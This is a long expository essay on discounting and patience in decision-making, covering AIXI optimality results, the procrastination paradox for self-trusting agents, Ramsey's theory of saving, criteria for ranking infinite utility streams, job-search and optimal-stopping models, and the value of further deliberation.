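In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* (2000), Hutter expected a long enough horizon, or a general enough prior, to remove most problems of deciding how much to explore. But Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI eventually stops exploring, and so may never find out that it could do better.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, asked whether any agent could avoid this failure. They compared the reward an agent can expect from its present position with the most any agent could expect from there. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap shrinks to zero in every environment of a given class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap over its life so far shrinks to zero, so it can keep making mistakes as long as they become rare enough.

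Lattimore and Hutter prove that no agent with a computable discount is strongly optimal for the class of all deterministic computable environments. Weakly optimal agents exist under geometric discounting, but none of them is computable. With the weights 1/(k(k + 1)), which make the horizon grow as the agent ages, no agent is even weakly optimal.

The proofs use an environment with two actions, up and down. Up always earns half a point, and down earns less. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop choosing down many times in a row. But another environment may look identical until then and give a full point per cycle forever after a long enough run of down, which the agent will never discover.

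A weakly optimal agent can keep testing such runs, provided the tests take up a shrinking share of its time. This is possible under geometric discounting, because the agent gives little weight to anything a very long run would unlock. The runs worth testing get longer as the agent ages under the weights 1/(k(k + 1)). In cycle 1,000 it might have to choose down until cycle 2,000, and in cycle 10,000 until cycle 20,000. By the end of each test, the agent has spent half its life on it, so its average loss can't shrink to zero. Power discounting does help agents learn in narrower classes of environment, where they can always recover from a mistake.

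Neither standard gives an agent any reason to be quick. An agent that wasted its first million cycles could still qualify. So could one that had trapped itself in a situation where its actions made no difference, since it would then be doing as well as any agent could from there.

A finite lifetime avoids the infinite limit but doesn't guarantee sensible choices. AIXI's weights depend on the programming language used to measure program length. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that for any lifetime m there is a language under which AIXI assigns every plan the same value, so a deadline gives it no reason to prefer an efficient plan. Each program in this language begins with m extra bits that scramble the agent's first m actions, and because all combinations of bits have equal weight, every action has the same prospects. The language is contrived, and the result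 fails if the lifetime increases while the language stays the same.

### Simulated agents

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, tested several discount functions in AIXIjs, a program that simulates agents of this family in a web browser. Their agent was given the rules of its environment, so it did not have to learn them. In each cycle it could take 4 points at once or move one step along a path that gave no points for five steps and 1,000 on the sixth. Taking the 4 points sent it back to the start of the path. Over 200 cycles, an agent that always took the 4 points earned 792 points, and one that always followed the path earned 33,000.

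With a geometric discount, the agent earned 792 points when γ was 0.4 or less and 33,000 when γ was 0.6 or more. At γ = 0.5 it wavered between the two. With power discounting and an exponent of −1.01, it took the small reward for about 100 cycles, then switched back and forth, and finally kept to the path, earning 15,412 points in total.

Hyperbolic discounting gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + κt). At κ = 1.8, the agent planned in each of 200 cycles to take 4 points once more and then follow the path, but it never set off. Lamont and colleagues describe it as "eternally procrastinating".

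These runs illustrate the patterns better than they test the formulas. A higher κ should make an agent less patient, yet the simulated agents followed the path when κ was above 1.8 and took the small reward when it was lower. Under the published formula, 1,000 points five steps away should count as 100 points at κ = 1.8, so an exact planner would set off at once. The power-discounting agent should also have set off in its first cycle, when the large reward counted as more than 160 points. Lamont and colleagues attribute the wavering at γ = 0.5 to their planning method, which samples possible futures instead of comparing them all. Similar planning errors, or a difference between the code and the formula, may explain the other discrepancies.

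The formula does produce endless procrastination at a higher κ. With κ = 10, an agent that looks ten steps ahead, as the hyperbolic agent did in the simulations, values the 1,000 points at 19.6 if they are five steps away and 16.4 if they are six steps away. Waiting one cycle loses 3.2 points and gains 4 immediately, so the agent waits. It doesn't plan to wait a second time, because at their present value a further delay would lose 2.3 points and gain only 0.4. But when the next cycle comes, the figures are 3.2 and 4 again, so the agent waits again.

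### Leaving the button to a successor

All these agents delay because waiting brings either a better reward later or a few points now. In the procrastination paradox, the agent gains nothing by waiting but may still wait for ever. Eliezer Yudkowsky described the paradox in a short report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) lists it among the results of a workshop that December. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) analysed the paradox in more detail in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*.

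The agent wants someone to press a certain button and doesn't care when. In each cycle it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing, it will be in the same position in the next cycle, with the same program. It reasons that its next self will either press the button or have found an argument showing that someone will press it later, so it doesn't need to press now. Every later self reasons in the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. Unlike the owner of the wine, this agent has a best plan available, since pressing now is as good as pressing in any other cycle, so its failure comes from faulty reasoning.

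To locate the fault, Fallenstein and Soares study an agent that relies on formal proofs. It presses the button by default, and refrains only if it can prove that refraining is at least as good. Its next self will follow the same rule, so to prove this the agent must assume that whatever its next self proves is true. If both selves use the same axioms, the agent is assuming that whatever it can prove itself is true. This is dangerous because of Löb's theorem, a relative of Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Under the theorem, if a theory proves that a statement is true whenever it is provable in that theory, then the theory also proves the statement. An agent whose axioms include "if I can prove that someone will press the button, then someone will" can therefore prove that someone will, even though nobody intends to.

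The standard axioms of mathematics include no such guarantee. An agent that uses them can't complete the argument, so it presses the button. But for the same reason it can't approve obviously harmless changes to its own program, a difficulty known as the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares want an agent that can trust its successors without leaving everything to them.

The same problem arises with probabilities as with proofs. *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* describes an endless line of agents, each of which must press a button unless it is certain that a later one will. Every agent can be certain of this, so that none of them presses, and their beliefs are still consistent with one another. Each agent's belief depends on the next agent's and never on an actual press, which one commenter compares to a recursive definition without a base case.

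One proposed repair effectively gives the agent a deadline. The agent starts with a strong set of axioms, T₇, from which it can prove that a weaker set, T₆, is trustworthy. T₆ does the same for T₅, and the chain continues down to T₀, which can't be used to prove any set trustworthy. The agent can then pass the job to a successor seven times, after which the last successor has to press the button. But the agent can also justify only seven changes to its program.

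Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff constructed an endless sequence of theories in which each proves the next consistent. But Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, notes that these theories are unsound, meaning that they prove some false statements even though they never contradict themselves. "Someone will press the button" can be one of these false statements, and *Vingean Reflection* reports that an agent using this sequence falls into the paradox.

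Fallenstein's own sequence of theories is sound because the theories guarantee one another's correctness only for statements that, if false, fail at some definite time. One such statement is that, for every time t, the AI has not destroyed the world by t. The guarantee doesn't cover "Someone will press the button eventually", because there is always more time in which someone could press it, so the statement never fails at a definite time.

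Discounting makes the guarantee apply to the agent's goal. Once the weights have a finite total, Fallenstein and Soares can restate "this plan is at least as good as that one" as a series of checks, one for each time. Each check adds the rewards up to that time to the most that could still follow. At γ = 0.95, a button still unpressed after 100 cycles can contribute at most 0.6% of its original value, so a plan that keeps postponing the press eventually fails a check.

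This repair changes the agent's goal so that it prefers an early press to a late one. A commenter on *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* is unsure whether every goal should have this form, and asks whether a wonderful civilisation that eventually died out could ever last long enough to be almost as good as one that lasted for ever.

*Vingean Reflection* mentions two other designs that avoid both the paradox and the Löbian obstacle. An agent that uses the "consistency waterfall" has to rewrite itself at every step so that its past self can trust it. An agent that uses "parametric polymorphism" doesn't have to rewrite itself, but it trusts exact copies of itself on only some of its goals, and only on their future decisions, not the present one.

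A known last cycle doesn't rule out a long delay, though some readers doubt that the paradox matters because it needs an endless future. The final agent presses the button because it can't pass the job on. Each earlier agent can correctly prove that this will happen, and since none of them cares about the date, they may all leave the button alone until then. If they do, and the machine breaks down one cycle early, nobody presses it.

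## Saving for an endless future without discounting

The owner of the wine has to drink the whole bottle at once. If she could drink it a little at a time, she would also have to decide how to spread it out. Economists study that decision with an imaginary cake. Suppose the cake has size 100 and neither grows nor spoils. Eating an amount c in one period gives the eater √c points, so each extra bite in the same period adds less than the one before.

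If the eater has T periods, her best plan is to eat an equal slice of 100/T in each. Eating 16 in one period and 4 in another gives her 4 + 2 = 6 points, while eating 10 in each gives her about 6.3. Evening out any two unequal slices raises her total in the same way. With equal slices, she gets T × √(100/T) = 10√T points.

| Periods | Slice in each period | Total points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 |
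| 4 | 25 | 20 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1,000 |

Her total grows without bound as she gets more time, but the slices shrink towards zero. In the limit, her plan is to eat nothing, which gives her no points.

She can do far better by eating 100/(t(t + 1)) in period t. Her slices are then 50, 16.7, 8.3 and so on, which add up to exactly one cake, and her points add up to infinity. But this plan isn't the best either, because evening out the first two slices would gain her 0.4 points. No plan is best, because the cake can't provide equal slices for ever unless they are zero, so any plan under which she eats something has two unequal slices that she could even out. Mitra and Sorger (2015), in *Noncooperative Resource Exploitation by Patient Players*, trace this result to the economist David Gale.

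With a discount factor below 1, there is a single best plan. Under this plan, the last crumb she eats now is worth as much to her as the same crumb next period, after discounting. The marginal utility of a slice c, the extra points per unit from eating slightly more, is 1/(2√c). If the next slice is c′ and γ = 0.9, then 1/(2√c) = 0.9/(2√c′), so c′ = 0.81c. For the slices to add up to 100, the first must be 19. She eats 19, then 15.4, then 12.5, and has finished 88% of the cake after ten periods. At γ = 0.99, the first slice is about 2, and she has eaten only 18% after ten periods.

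Rivals, like discounting, can give people a reason to eat sooner. Mitra and Sorger study several people who eat from one cake without any agreement. With three eaters, square-root utility, no discounting and a cake of 100 units, their formula gives an equilibrium in which each person eats a quarter of whatever is left in each period. Each eats 25 units, then 6.25, then about 1.6, and gets a total of 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 10 points. Nobody gains by eating more slowly, because the other two would eat half of anything she left. If the three agreed to share the cake equally over ten periods, each would get about 18 points.

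### Ramsey's case against impatience

Unlike the cake, a nation's capital can grow. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, asked how much of its income a nation should save if it will last for ever with a constant population and no disasters. He refused to discount later enjoyment because he considered discounting "ethically indefensible" and a result of weak imagination. Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, quotes the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who similarly argued that the time at which someone lives can't affect the value of their happiness, so a utilitarian must care about posterity as much as about contemporaries.

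Even a low rate of pure impatience conflicts with this principle. At 0.7% a year, a person's happiness counts half as much if she lives a hundred years later, and a quarter as much if two hundred. The argument doesn't apply to discounting for risk, or to discounting because later people are likely to be richer. It may not apply to a person's own future either. Ramsey had seemed more willing to discount in an earlier after-dinner talk to the Apostles, a private society he belonged to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) reports the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation that the talk expressed Ramsey's personal discount rate, while the paper concerned a public one.

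Without discounting, Ramsey had to compare plans whose total enjoyment is infinite. He assumed that economic progress can't raise enjoyment per year beyond some maximum, which he called bliss. A nation might reach bliss because people have all they want or because more capital no longer increases output, or it might only approach it. Ramsey added up the amounts by which enjoyment falls short of bliss, instead of adding up enjoyment itself.

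The best plan is the one with the smallest total shortfall from bliss. Suppose bliss is 8 points a year. A nation that has 5 points a year for ten years and 8 from then on has a total shortfall of 30. One that has 3 points a year for five years and then 8 has a shortfall of 25, so its plan is better, although both nations' points add up to infinity. A nation that stays at 7 for ever has an infinite shortfall and does worse than either. This method doesn't work for the cake eater, because she can't keep eating any fixed amount a year for ever.

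### The Keynes–Ramsey rule

Saving more brings bliss closer but leaves less to enjoy now. John Maynard Keynes showed Ramsey a short way to find the balance. Suppose the nation spends x and saves z this year. Let U(x) be its enjoyment, u(x) the marginal utility of spending, and B bliss.

1. If the nation spends one pound more, it gains u(x).
2. It has then saved one pound less, so it needs an extra 1/z of a year to build up the same capital.
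3. Everything that follows happens 1/z of a year later. Over the whole future, the nation gets that much more time at its present level of enjoyment and that much less time at bliss, a loss of (B − U(x))/z.

At the best level of saving, the gain equals the loss:

z × u(x) = B − U(x).

The amount saved multiplied by the marginal utility of spending equals the present shortfall from bliss. This rule balances the pleasure of spending another pound against the utility lost by delaying the entire approach to bliss.

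Ramsey illustrates the rule with a family whose income is £500 a year. He supposes that spending £200 a year gives the family 3 points a year, that bliss is 8, and that an extra pound of spending would add about a sixtieth of a point. The family should save the other £300. Spending one pound more would delay its progress towards bliss by a three-hundredth of a year. Since the family is 5 points a year short of bliss, the delay would lose it 5/300 of a point, or a sixtieth, which cancels the gain from the extra pound. Ramsey concedes that saving 60% of income is far more than anyone would normally recommend.

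The rule contains no interest rate. A higher rate makes the nation richer sooner, but it doesn't change how much to save out of a given income unless the rate is zero. Discounting makes the interest rate matter. In one of Ramsey's special cases, a community lives off its capital, and its marginal utility falls with a fixed power of its spending. If that power is 2 and capital earns 5% a year, his formula gives these savings:

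| Discount rate per year | Share of income saved |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 1% | 40% |
| 3% | 20% |
| 5% | 0% |

At rates above 5%, the community runs down its capital and goes into debt until it can barely subsist. Ramsey also considered a country whose families discount at different rates. In the long run the more patient families reach bliss and the others live at subsistence level.

Ramsey also found that someone who will live for a fixed number of years saves less than a community that lasts for ever. If she lives long enough, she builds up capital for a time and then spends it down to the amount she wants to leave her heirs.

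The same timing condition applies to the cake and the nation. Tannira and Bettencourt derive it by moving a small amount of consumption from one date to another. Under the best plan, no such move brings a gain, so the return on a saved unit plus the growth rate of marginal utility must equal the discount rate at every date. With 5% interest and no discounting, marginal utility must fall by 5% a year, so the nation's consumption rises. The cake earns no interest, so if the eater discounts, marginal utility must rise and her slices must shrink. If she doesn't discount, marginal utility must stay constant, which would require equal slices for ever.

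### Comparing running totals

Ramsey's method depends on a highest level of utility, called bliss, that the nation can reach or approach. The economist Tjalling Koopmans adapted the method to a growing population in a 1965 paper for the *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*. He replaced bliss with the golden rule path, on which consumption per head is the highest that the economy can sustain for ever.

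The overtaking criterion needs no such benchmark. Carl Christian von Weizsäcker and Hiroshi Atsumi each proposed it in 1965, and Gale's work of 1967 helped to establish it. The planner adds up each plan's points up to some date, then moves that date later and later. One plan is at least as good as another if, from some date onwards, its running total is never lower. A plan that earns two points per period is therefore better than a plan that earns one, although both totals are infinite. When two plans have a finite shortfall from bliss, the one with the smaller shortfall also overtakes the other.

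But some pairs of plans take turns in the lead for ever:

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points from plan A | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Running total of A | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Points from plan B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Running total of B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

Plan A leads after every odd period and plan B after every even one, so neither is at least as good as the other. The criterion therefore leaves them unranked, rather than ranking them as equally good.

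Models of whole economies can also lack an optimal plan. Fabbri, Faggian and Freni (2016), in *Non-Existence of Optimal Programs in Continuous Time*, describe an economy with two kinds of capital that can cycle forever around its golden rule. If this economy starts close to the golden rule and the future is not discounted, no plan is at least as good as every other. A weaker criterion rejects a plan only if another plan eventually stays ahead of it by a fixed margin, and staying at the golden rule meets this criterion.

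The cake problem has no best plan for a different reason. Whichever plan the eater picks, she can get one that overtakes it by evening out two slices. The criterion can rank these two plans, but there is always a better plan than the one she picks.

Overtaking isn't perfectly neutral about time either. A plan that gives 1, 0, 1, 0, … beats one that gives 0, 1, 0, 1, …, because its running total is sometimes higher and never lower. Lauwers regards preferring the first plan as a form of impatience. The planner could avoid it by comparing totals only after every second period, when they are always equal.

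### Conditions that force impatience

Koopmans approached the question from the other side. Instead of starting with weights for each period, he asked which conditions a sensible ranking of endless streams should meet. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, proved that a few simple ones imply impatience for at least some broad classes of streams. In a later version, which Lauwers sets out, there are five conditions:

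- Continuity: if every period changes only very slightly, a stream doesn't jump in the ranking.
- Sensitivity: a change in the first period alone can sometimes make a stream better.
- Independence: the ranking of what happens in some periods doesn't depend on what happens in the others.
- Stationarity: if two streams begin with the same period, removing it and moving everything else forward leaves their order unchanged.
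- Monotonicity: a stream that is at least as good in every period is at least as good overall.

Any complete ranking that meets all five conditions must order bounded streams by a discounted sum, with a discount factor γ strictly between 0 and 1. The conditions don't determine γ, and none of them is explicitly about impatience.

Continuity rules out equal weights. Suppose a planner who weights all periods equally can give up one point today to gain a millionth of a point in every later period. She should accept, because she recovers the loss after a million periods and is ahead from then on. She should also accept a billionth of a point per period, or any other gain above zero, but refuse if the gain is exactly zero. Lowering the gain from a billionth of a point to zero therefore reverses her answer, even though each later period changes by only a billionth. At γ = 0.99 there is no such jump,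 because she accepts only if the gain is above about a hundredth of a point.

Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, continued this work using two different measures of how close streams are. One result, which he credited to Menahem Yaari, starts from equal treatment instead of deriving weights. It concerns three conditions:

- Continuity, as before.
- Strong Pareto: a stream that is better in at least one period and worse in none is better overall.
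- Equal treatment, or finite anonymity: swapping the points of any two periods makes a stream neither better nor worse.

No complete ranking meets all three. Two streams show the conflict. Stream X begins with 0 and stream Y with 1. After that they are identical, rising repeatedly from 0 to 1 in smaller and smaller steps: first 0, 1, then 0, ½, 1, then 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1, and so on. By strong Pareto, Y is better than X.

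Suppose we take the staircase in X with steps of a hundredth, move the 1 at its top to the first period, shift the rest of the staircase along by one period, and put the 0 from the first period at the bottom. This only rearranges X, so by equal treatment the new stream is exactly as good as X. The new stream begins with 1 and differs from Y by at most a hundredth in any period. Using a later staircase makes the difference as small as we like, so by continuity Y can't be better than X, which contradicts strong Pareto.

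Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra showed in 2003 that giving up continuity isn't enough to save equal treatment if the planner also wants to give every stream a numerical score, with better streams always scoring higher. For each real number between 0 and 1, one can construct a pair of streams of zeros and ones in which the second has one extra point. Strong Pareto requires a gap between the two scores, and together with equal treatment it prevents the gaps of different pairs from overlapping. Every gap would then contain a different fraction, which is impossible because there are more real numbers than fractions. Crespo, Núñez and Rincón–Zapatero (2007), in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams*, showed that no numerical score can reproduce the overtaking ranking either.

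### Which condition should go?

Those who reject discounting can reply that we should drop continuity instead. Koopmans defended it on the ground that a small change in a prospect shouldn't drastically change its rank, but the size of a change here means the largest difference in any single period, however many periods it affects. In the staircase example, the rearranged stream has a hundredth of a point less than Y in each of a hundred periods, which adds up to one point. A planner who cares equally about every period has no reason to call that loss small.

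Whether a ranking is continuous also depends on how the distance between streams is measured. Lauwers points out that if any two distinct streams count as far apart, every ranking is continuous and the condition excludes nothing. Continuity is largely a mathematical convenience, so it is easier to give up than equal treatment, which is a moral claim about people who live at different times.

Giving it up doesn't produce a usable complete ranking, though. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that complete rankings with strong Pareto and equal treatment exist, but Lauwers and William Zame later proved that nobody can describe one explicitly. A planner who wants equal treatment, strong Pareto and a rule she can apply must therefore leave some pairs of streams unranked, as overtaking does. This matters little if one of her available plans beats all the others, as in Ramsey's problem.

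Discounting is also defended on the grounds that without it, morality can demand too much of one generation. Kenneth Arrow imagined an investment that pays off for ever. Without discounting, its benefits exceed any finite loss to the first generation, so that generation may have to give up almost everything to make it. Arrow thought it wrong to demand so much. Koopmans said he would have preferred to treat generations equally, but concluded that it was "perhaps a pity, but not a sin" to deny distant generations a permanently higher standard of living when providing it would require great sacrifice from the present one.

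The sacrifice needn't be so large. In Ramsey's special case, an undiscounted community saves half its income if marginal utility falls with the square of spending, but only a quarter if it falls with the fourth power. A planner who thinks an extra pound matters much more to poor people than to rich ones will therefore ask less of an early, poorer generation, without giving later people less weight. Hammond and Stern (2018) describe Arrow's acceptance of Koopmans's argument as perhaps reluctant, and defend another form of equal treatment. They ask what people would choose if they didn't know who they would be and the size of the future population was uncertain.

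Discounting can also favour destroying a resource that could have lasted for ever. In an example from Lauwers, generations that leave a forest mostly alone get 0.1 points each, and those that fell it at full speed get 1. If n generations hold back and the next n fell at full speed, the forest dies and everyone afterwards gets nothing. Careful felling would give every generation 0.25 points. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the planner prefers to hold back for 79 generations and then destroy the forest over the next 79. Making her more patient postpones the destruction but never prevents it, as long as γ stays below 1. Under the overtaking criterion, careful felling is better, because its running total passes that of the destructive plan after about 350 generations.

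### Waste and delay

An undiscounted planner may have no best plan and may be unable to compare some of her plans, but she can still recognise waste. If the cake eater throws away a tenth of the cake, then however she eats the rest, she could have eaten the discarded piece in some period and eaten no less in any other, so the wasteful plan is worse by strong Pareto. Comparing average rewards can miss waste, which is why Hutter's agent could waste its first million days and still have a perfect average. Those lost days count under the overtaking criterion, because the agent's running total never recovers the reward it missed.

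The planner wastes nothing by delaying a single point, because it is worth the same to her whenever it arrives. But if a reform would bring one extra point in every period forever, introducing it one period late loses a point and gains nothing in return. Keynes's argument includes a loss of this kind, which gives Ramsey's nation a reason to hurry even without discounting or a deadline.

The cake eater has much less reason to hurry. If she skips a period and then follows the same plan one period late, her running total is behind by only the points from the latest slice in the original schedule, and the slices shrink towards zero. Under the plan that starts with a slice of 50, she is about 7 points behind after the first period and a tenth of a point behind after a hundred periods.

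## A job seeker who can wait: patience raises standards and slows decisions

Unlike the nation in Ramsey's model, which knows what it will gain by saving, a woman looking for a job doesn't know whether tomorrow's offer will be better than today's. The more time she has, the choosier she can be. The economist John McCall modelled her decision in 1970. QuantEcon's *Job Search I*, a lecture from an online economics course, explains that if she waits too long, she puts off income she would rather have sooner, but if she accepts too early, she misses better offers that might have followed.

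In a simple version of the model, the job seeker gets one offer per period. The wage is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. If she accepts, she keeps the job at that wage for ever. If she refuses, she earns nothing that period and can't go back to the offer.

### The reservation value

A job at wage w is worth w/(1 − γ) to her. Refusing is worth the same whatever the offer was, because it tells her nothing about the next one. She should therefore accept every offer above some fixed level and refuse every offer below it. This level is her reservation value, the lowest offer she will accept instead of continuing to search. Border (2000), in *Notes on Simple Job Search Models*, finds it by asking when one more search would exactly pay for itself:

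1. If she refuses an offer of w, she gives up w in the present period.
2. The next offer is higher with probability 1 − w, and then it is higher by (1 − w)/2 on average. Her expected gain is therefore (1 − w)²/2 per period, starting next period. If the next offer is lower, she loses nothing more, because at the reservation value continuing to search is worth as much as a job at w.
3. One extra point in every period from the next one onwards is worth γ/(1 − γ) now.

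At the reservation value, the loss equals the gain:

w = γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − w)²/2.

Multiplying out gives γw² − 2w + γ = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is

w = (1 − √(1 − γ²))/γ.

She accepts each offer with probability 1 − w, so on average she sees 1/(1 − w) offers.

| γ | Reservation value | Average number of offers | Average wage accepted | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 1.4 | 0.63 | 1 period |
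| 0.9 | 0.63 | 2.7 | 0.81 | 6.6 periods |
| 0.99 | 0.87 | 7.6 | 0.93 | 69 periods |
| 0.999 | 0.96 | 23 | 0.98 | 693 periods |

With less time pressure, she optimises harder for job quality. The most patient seeker in the table refuses wages of 0.9, which the others would accept at once. She ends up with a better job but starts it later.

The search lengthens slowly as γ approaches 1, though. When γ is close to 1, the average number of offers is about 1/√(2(1 − γ)), so 1 − γ has to become a hundred times smaller to make the search ten times as long. The same square root appeared in Hutter's example of the agent that puts off action b. The job seeker's effective horizon grows much faster than her search, which takes up about 40% of it at γ = 0.9 and only 3% at γ = 0.999.

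Border shows that unemployment benefit also raises her standards, because it makes refusing less painful. A wider spread of wages around the same average has the same effect, since she can refuse the bad offers and keep the good ones. In QuantEcon's main example, wages range from 10 to 60, with an average of about 43 and a benefit of 25. A seeker with γ = 0.99 accepts only wages of about 47 or more.

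Insecure jobs lower her standards. If she loses her job with probability α in each period, (1 − α)γ replaces γ in Border's formula. At γ = 0.99, a 1% chance of dismissal per period reduces her reservation value from 0.87 to 0.82. A 1% chance of dying has the same effect on her standards, but it is worse for her because a dismissed worker can search again.

These formulas assume that she knows what offers to expect. Evans and McGough (2021) studied job seekers who don't, and who revise their estimate of the value of waiting over time. In a stable labour market, their decisions converge to the optimal rule.

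At γ = 1 the formula gives a reservation value of 1. Every offer is below that, so she refuses them all and never works, even though any job would have been better. Maximizing average reward doesn't give her a best standard either. Holding out for 0.9 earns her a long-run average of 0.95 per period, holding out for 0.99 earns her 0.995, and the extra search time doesn't affect that average.

Unlimited patience makes the job seeker's search endless only because the top wage is out of reach, so a better offer is always possible. If wages came in hundredths, from 0.01 up to 1, one offer in a hundred would pay the top wage. Once γ exceeded about 0.9999, she would refuse everything else and get the top wage after 100 offers on average.

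### Deadlines and offers that don't come back

Suppose instead that she wants a single contract with a one-off fee between 0 and 1, and that she doesn't discount. She knows how many offers she will get, and if she refuses them all she earns nothing.

*Optimal Stopping*, a set of lecture slides, solves this problem by working backwards. Continuing is worth 0 with no offers left and 0.5, the average fee, with one left. With two left, she should accept the first if it is above 0.5. This happens half the time, and those offers average 0.75. Otherwise she takes the last offer, which averages 0.5, so continuing with two left is worth the average of 0.75 and 0.5, or 0.625. In general, if continuing is worth A with some number of offers left, it is worth (1 + A²)/2 with one more. That gives 0.695 with three left and 0.86 with ten.

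These values are also her reservation values, so her standards fall as the deadline approaches, whereas a seeker with a constant discount factor and no deadline never changes hers. A longer deadline makes her choosier at the start. According to *Optimal Stopping for the Uniform Distribution* (Gnedin, 2026), a seeker with a large number n of offers gets about 2/n less than the maximum, and on average she stops after a third of them. With 300 offers, she stops around the hundredth and gets about 0.993. Someone who could see all 300 in advance would get about 0.997.

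The owner of the improving wine also had a deadline, and her best choice was to wait until the last day. The seeker stops much earlier because she can't return to an offer she has refused. If she could, and lost nothing by searching, she would look at all 300 offers and take the best. So the deadline alone doesn't make her hurry.

Being able to go back to a refused offer makes no difference to a job seeker who discounts the future. Border proves that she should use the same reservation value either way. That value never falls, so an offer she once refused would never become acceptable later.

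More time helps less when only the best option counts as success. In the secretary problem, an employer tries to hire the best of n applicants, interviewing them in random order, learning only how they rank against one another, and hiring or rejecting each one on the spot. When n is large, the best rule is to reject the first 37% and then hire the first applicant who is better than all of those. This rule succeeds about 37% of the time, however large n becomes. But the number of applicants to reject grows with n, so an employer who followed the rule with infinitely many applicants would reject everyone, much as Hutter's immortal agent never takes action b.

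### Paying for each offer

A patient seeker with no deadline will stop if each offer costs her something. Suppose she again wants a one-off fee between 0 and 1 and pays c for every offer she looks at. If she has an offer of v, the next one will improve on it by (1 − v)²/2 on average. Setting this equal to c gives

v = 1 − √(2c),

the result in *Applications. Markov Models*, a textbook chapter on stopping problems. It holds whether or not she can go back to earlier offers, provided c is at most a half.

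| Cost per offer | Reservation value | Average number of offers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 0.005 | 0.90 | 10 |
| 0.00005 | 0.99 | 100 |

She doesn't mind how long the search takes. She stops because each further offer uses up something she values, which gives her a reason to limit how many she considers. She would follow the same rule if the offers arrived a year apart instead of a day apart.

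The cost has this effect because the fee is a single payment. In McCall's model the job lasts forever, and without discounting no finite cost per offer would stop her, because a wage even a thousandth of a point higher would eventually repay it.

### Trying an unknown machine

Patience also makes an agent more willing to experiment. The agent again chooses between a safe slot machine and an untested one, whose type a single pull reveals. This time the safe machine gives F points per pull, and the untested one is good with probability ψ.

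If F is above ψ, a test loses F − ψ points on average and brings later gains worth ψ(1 − F)γ/(1 − γ). Tannira and Bettencourt set the loss equal to the gain and solve for the safe payoff at which the agent is indifferent:

ν = ψ/(1 − γ + γψ).

This number is the Gittins index of the untested machine. The agent should test it if the safe machine pays less than ν. For a machine with a 20% chance of being good, the index rises steeply with patience:

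| γ | Gittins index at ψ = 0.2 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.71 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 0.999 | 0.996 |

An agent that cares only about the next pull compares the safe payoff with the untested machine's average payoff of 0.2. An agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 would interrupt a safe payoff of 0.7 per pull to test the machine, even though the test fails four times out of five.

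Patience doesn't lead to endless delay here, because one pull shows whether a machine is good. Even with an unlimited number of untested machines, a very patient agent would find a good one after five tests on average, and no machine could be better. Testing would take longer if payoffs were noisy, since the agent would have to decide after every pull whether it had learned enough.

An agent with a fixed γ can still get stuck with an inferior machine, as Hutter warns, but a patient one loses little per pull. At γ = 0.99, an agent that already gets 0.97 points per pull never tests the other machine, so it misses at most 0.03 points per pull. This possible loss shrinks as γ approaches 1, but over an endless future even a small loss per pull adds up to an infinite number of points.

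### How long to think

An agent can apply the same test to its own deliberation. Suppose one option is worth 10 points and another is equally likely to be worth 4 or 14. If the agent has to choose now, it should take the 10, since the other option averages 9. If an hour's thought would reveal the second option's value, the agent would take 14 points half the time and 10 otherwise, for an average of 12. The hour is therefore worth up to 2 points. If the second option could be worth only 4 or 9, thinking about it couldn't change the agent's choice and would be worth nothing.

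The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, for a rational agent, free information never lowers the expected value of a decision and raises it whenever the information might change the choice. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes the traditional view that in any apparent exception, the information was not really free. So a thinker who loses nothing by waiting has no reason to stop as long as more thought might change her mind, and if it always might, she never acts.

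Good's result assumes that an agent can ignore what it has worked out. *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (2026) reports that this assumption fails for agents built on language models, which can do worse after extra computation. Such an agent may need to stop early even when delay itself does no harm.

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed that an agent should stop computing once the time and other resources it uses outweigh the expected improvement in the decision (*Cognitive Friction*, 2026). This balance depends on who is thinking. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) points out that a person and a language model could expect the same improvement from another step and still value that step differently, because the person also weighs the time and effort.

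*Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 2013; first appeared in 1987) works through a medical case. A computer in an intensive-care unit must estimate the probability that a patient has a certain condition before deciding on a costly treatment. The estimate gets more precise the longer the computer runs, but meanwhile the patient is gasping for breath. Horvitz multiplies the value of the estimate by a discount for delay that a physician specified in advance. As under the waiting rule, the computer should act when the product peaks.

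The discount also affects which method the computer should use. Horvitz compares a slow, precise method with a rougher one that makes faster progress at first. His curves have no numbers, but invented ones show the effect. Suppose that, before any discount for delay, the precise method's answer is worth t/(t + 10) after t seconds and the rougher method's is worth 0.6t/(t + 1).

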